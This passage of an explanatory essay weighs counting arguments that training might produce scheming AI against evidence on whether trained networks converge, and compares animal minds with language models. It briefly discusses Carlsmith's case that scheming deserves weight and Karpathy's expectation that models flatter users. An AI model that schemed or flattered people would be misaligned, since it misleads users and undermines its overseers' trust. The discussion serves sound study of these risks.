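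Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. In the example of two-by-two pictures, 64 rules fit all ten of the teacher's labels. On each of the six unlabelled pictures, half of these rules answer "smile" and half don't. A network that picked one of the 64 at random would therefore do no better than guessing on new pictures. Real networks usually do much better, so training must favour some rules heavily over others.

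This objection is decisive against treating every goal as equally likely, but weaker against Carlsmith's own looser argument that scheming deserves substantial weight because many routes lead to it and nobody has explained why training would avoid them all. Networks once had more trouble with new examples, and researchers spent years finding methods that helped, so someone who predicted trouble before those methods existed would have been right. Carlsmith's critics still need a reason to think that training favours honest goals in particular, because success at recognising new pictures doesn't provide one.

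In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. A long protein is very unlikely to assemble at random, but the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by altering the other. Gyges thinks AI development works the same way, with each system close to its predecessors and trained almost entirely on data produced by humans. If so, the minds anyone could build would be a small and fairly familiar part of Yudkowsky's map. The closest thing to drawing a mind at random is running an untrained neural network, which outputs noise.

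Gyges is right that we can't infer the probability of disaster from the number of possible minds Yudkowsky counts. Gyges also claims that the fear of AI rests entirely on that count, but this doesn't follow. Training can find the wrong one of two rules in a space of any size, and the network that detected clouds instead of tanks did so after learning from photographs taken by people. Gyges accepts that starting from human data doesn't guarantee a good result, since many of the values people have written about are bad for people.

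### Whether trained networks become alike

If training strongly favours some designs, different networks might end up much the same inside. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argued for this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). A network's *representation* of a picture or sentence is the list of numbers the network computes from it. Two networks are alike in Huh's sense if things with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

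To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures whose representations in the vision model were closest to it, and the ten captions whose representations in the language model were closest to its caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, although they had learned only from text.

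Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so a network has fewer possible designs as it becomes more general. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the shape of the ears. One that also has to describe what the animals are doing, guess their weight and predict which will run away needs something closer to a model of animals. If this is right, generality shrinks the space of possible minds even if they don't have to be consistent.

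The convergence Huh and colleagues measured is modest, however. The best score between language and vision was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With roughly a thousand pictures, matching by chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. They leave open whether the remaining gap is due to noise or to differences between the models.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without seeing how the two represented the same sentence. That would be impossible if the representations had no common structure. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, 2026) shows that making networks wider or deeper can raise some similarity scores by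 itself. After correcting for this, the researchers found that much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were.

The networks in these studies also learn from pictures and writing made by humans, often from the same websites. Some of the similarities between the networks may therefore come from how humans categorize the world. Networks trained on bat sonar would be a better test of whether all capable minds converge.

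*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two small networks that draw almost identical pictures of a skull but have very different internals. Each network draws by computing the colour at each point. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers then used ordinary training to make a second network, with the same layout, draw the same skull.

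The bred network was orderly inside. Changing a single connection could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing a connection tended to distort the skull in ways that made no sense for a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because it represents what should be one thing, such as the symmetry of the two sides, in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled* because separate features affect one another.

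This is a clear counterexample to the idea that the same performance requires the same internal organisation. It is less of a problem for Huh's argument, which predicts convergence among networks that do many tasks, because each of these networks drew only one picture. The trained network's disorder also makes it harder to adapt. Unlike the bred network, it can't produce a slightly different skull with a small change. An orderly design would be useful to a mind that has to cope with unfamiliar problems, though nobody yet knows how orderly the largest language models are by comparison.

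### What evolution reaches

Animal evolution provides a similar test. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that body plans depend heavily on accident but minds do not. In his account, complex brains and image-forming eyes evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as bees, and in molluscs such as octopuses. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had no brain comparable to ours or theirs.

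Some of these separate brains share information between senses. Cwyn Solvi, Selene Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Lars Chittka (2020) let bumblebees see cubes and spheres but not touch them, and rewarded only one shape with sugar water. In the dark, where the bees could touch the objects but not see them, they spent more time on the rewarded shape. They could recognize by touch what they had learned by sight, which is a limited form of integration. This ability evolved in a brain of about a million neurons, on a different branch of the animal kingdom from ours.

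Three lineages are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent. All three inherited some of the same genes for building eyes and nerves, and all evolved on one planet among animals that had to move, find food and avoid being eaten. Powell's cases are good evidence that this kind of life favours a certain kind of mind, but they aren't much evidence about a mind that never had to find its own food.

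Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues in a 2025 post, *The space of minds*, that animal intelligence is a single point in a large space, and that language models lie in a very different part of it. Natural selection gave animals drives to protect their bodies, gain status and reproduce. Developers train a language model first to imitate text and then to earn rewards on tasks they choose, and they keep the versions that users like. Karpathy expects the model to guess what the task is and to flatter the user, but sees no reason for it to fear death as an animal does.

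He also uses this contrast to explain why language models' abilities are so uneven. An animal faces many different problems, some set by other animals trying to outwit it, and failing at any one of them can kill it. A language model that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry" stayed in use because most customers wanted it for something else. On this view, the ability claim is roughly true of animals because of how they evolved, but it doesn't have to be true of an AI.

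Even in animals, natural selection removes only the flaws that reduce survival or reproduction. Moths steered well enough at night for millions of years, but because lamps are recent, many moths still circle them until they are exhausted.
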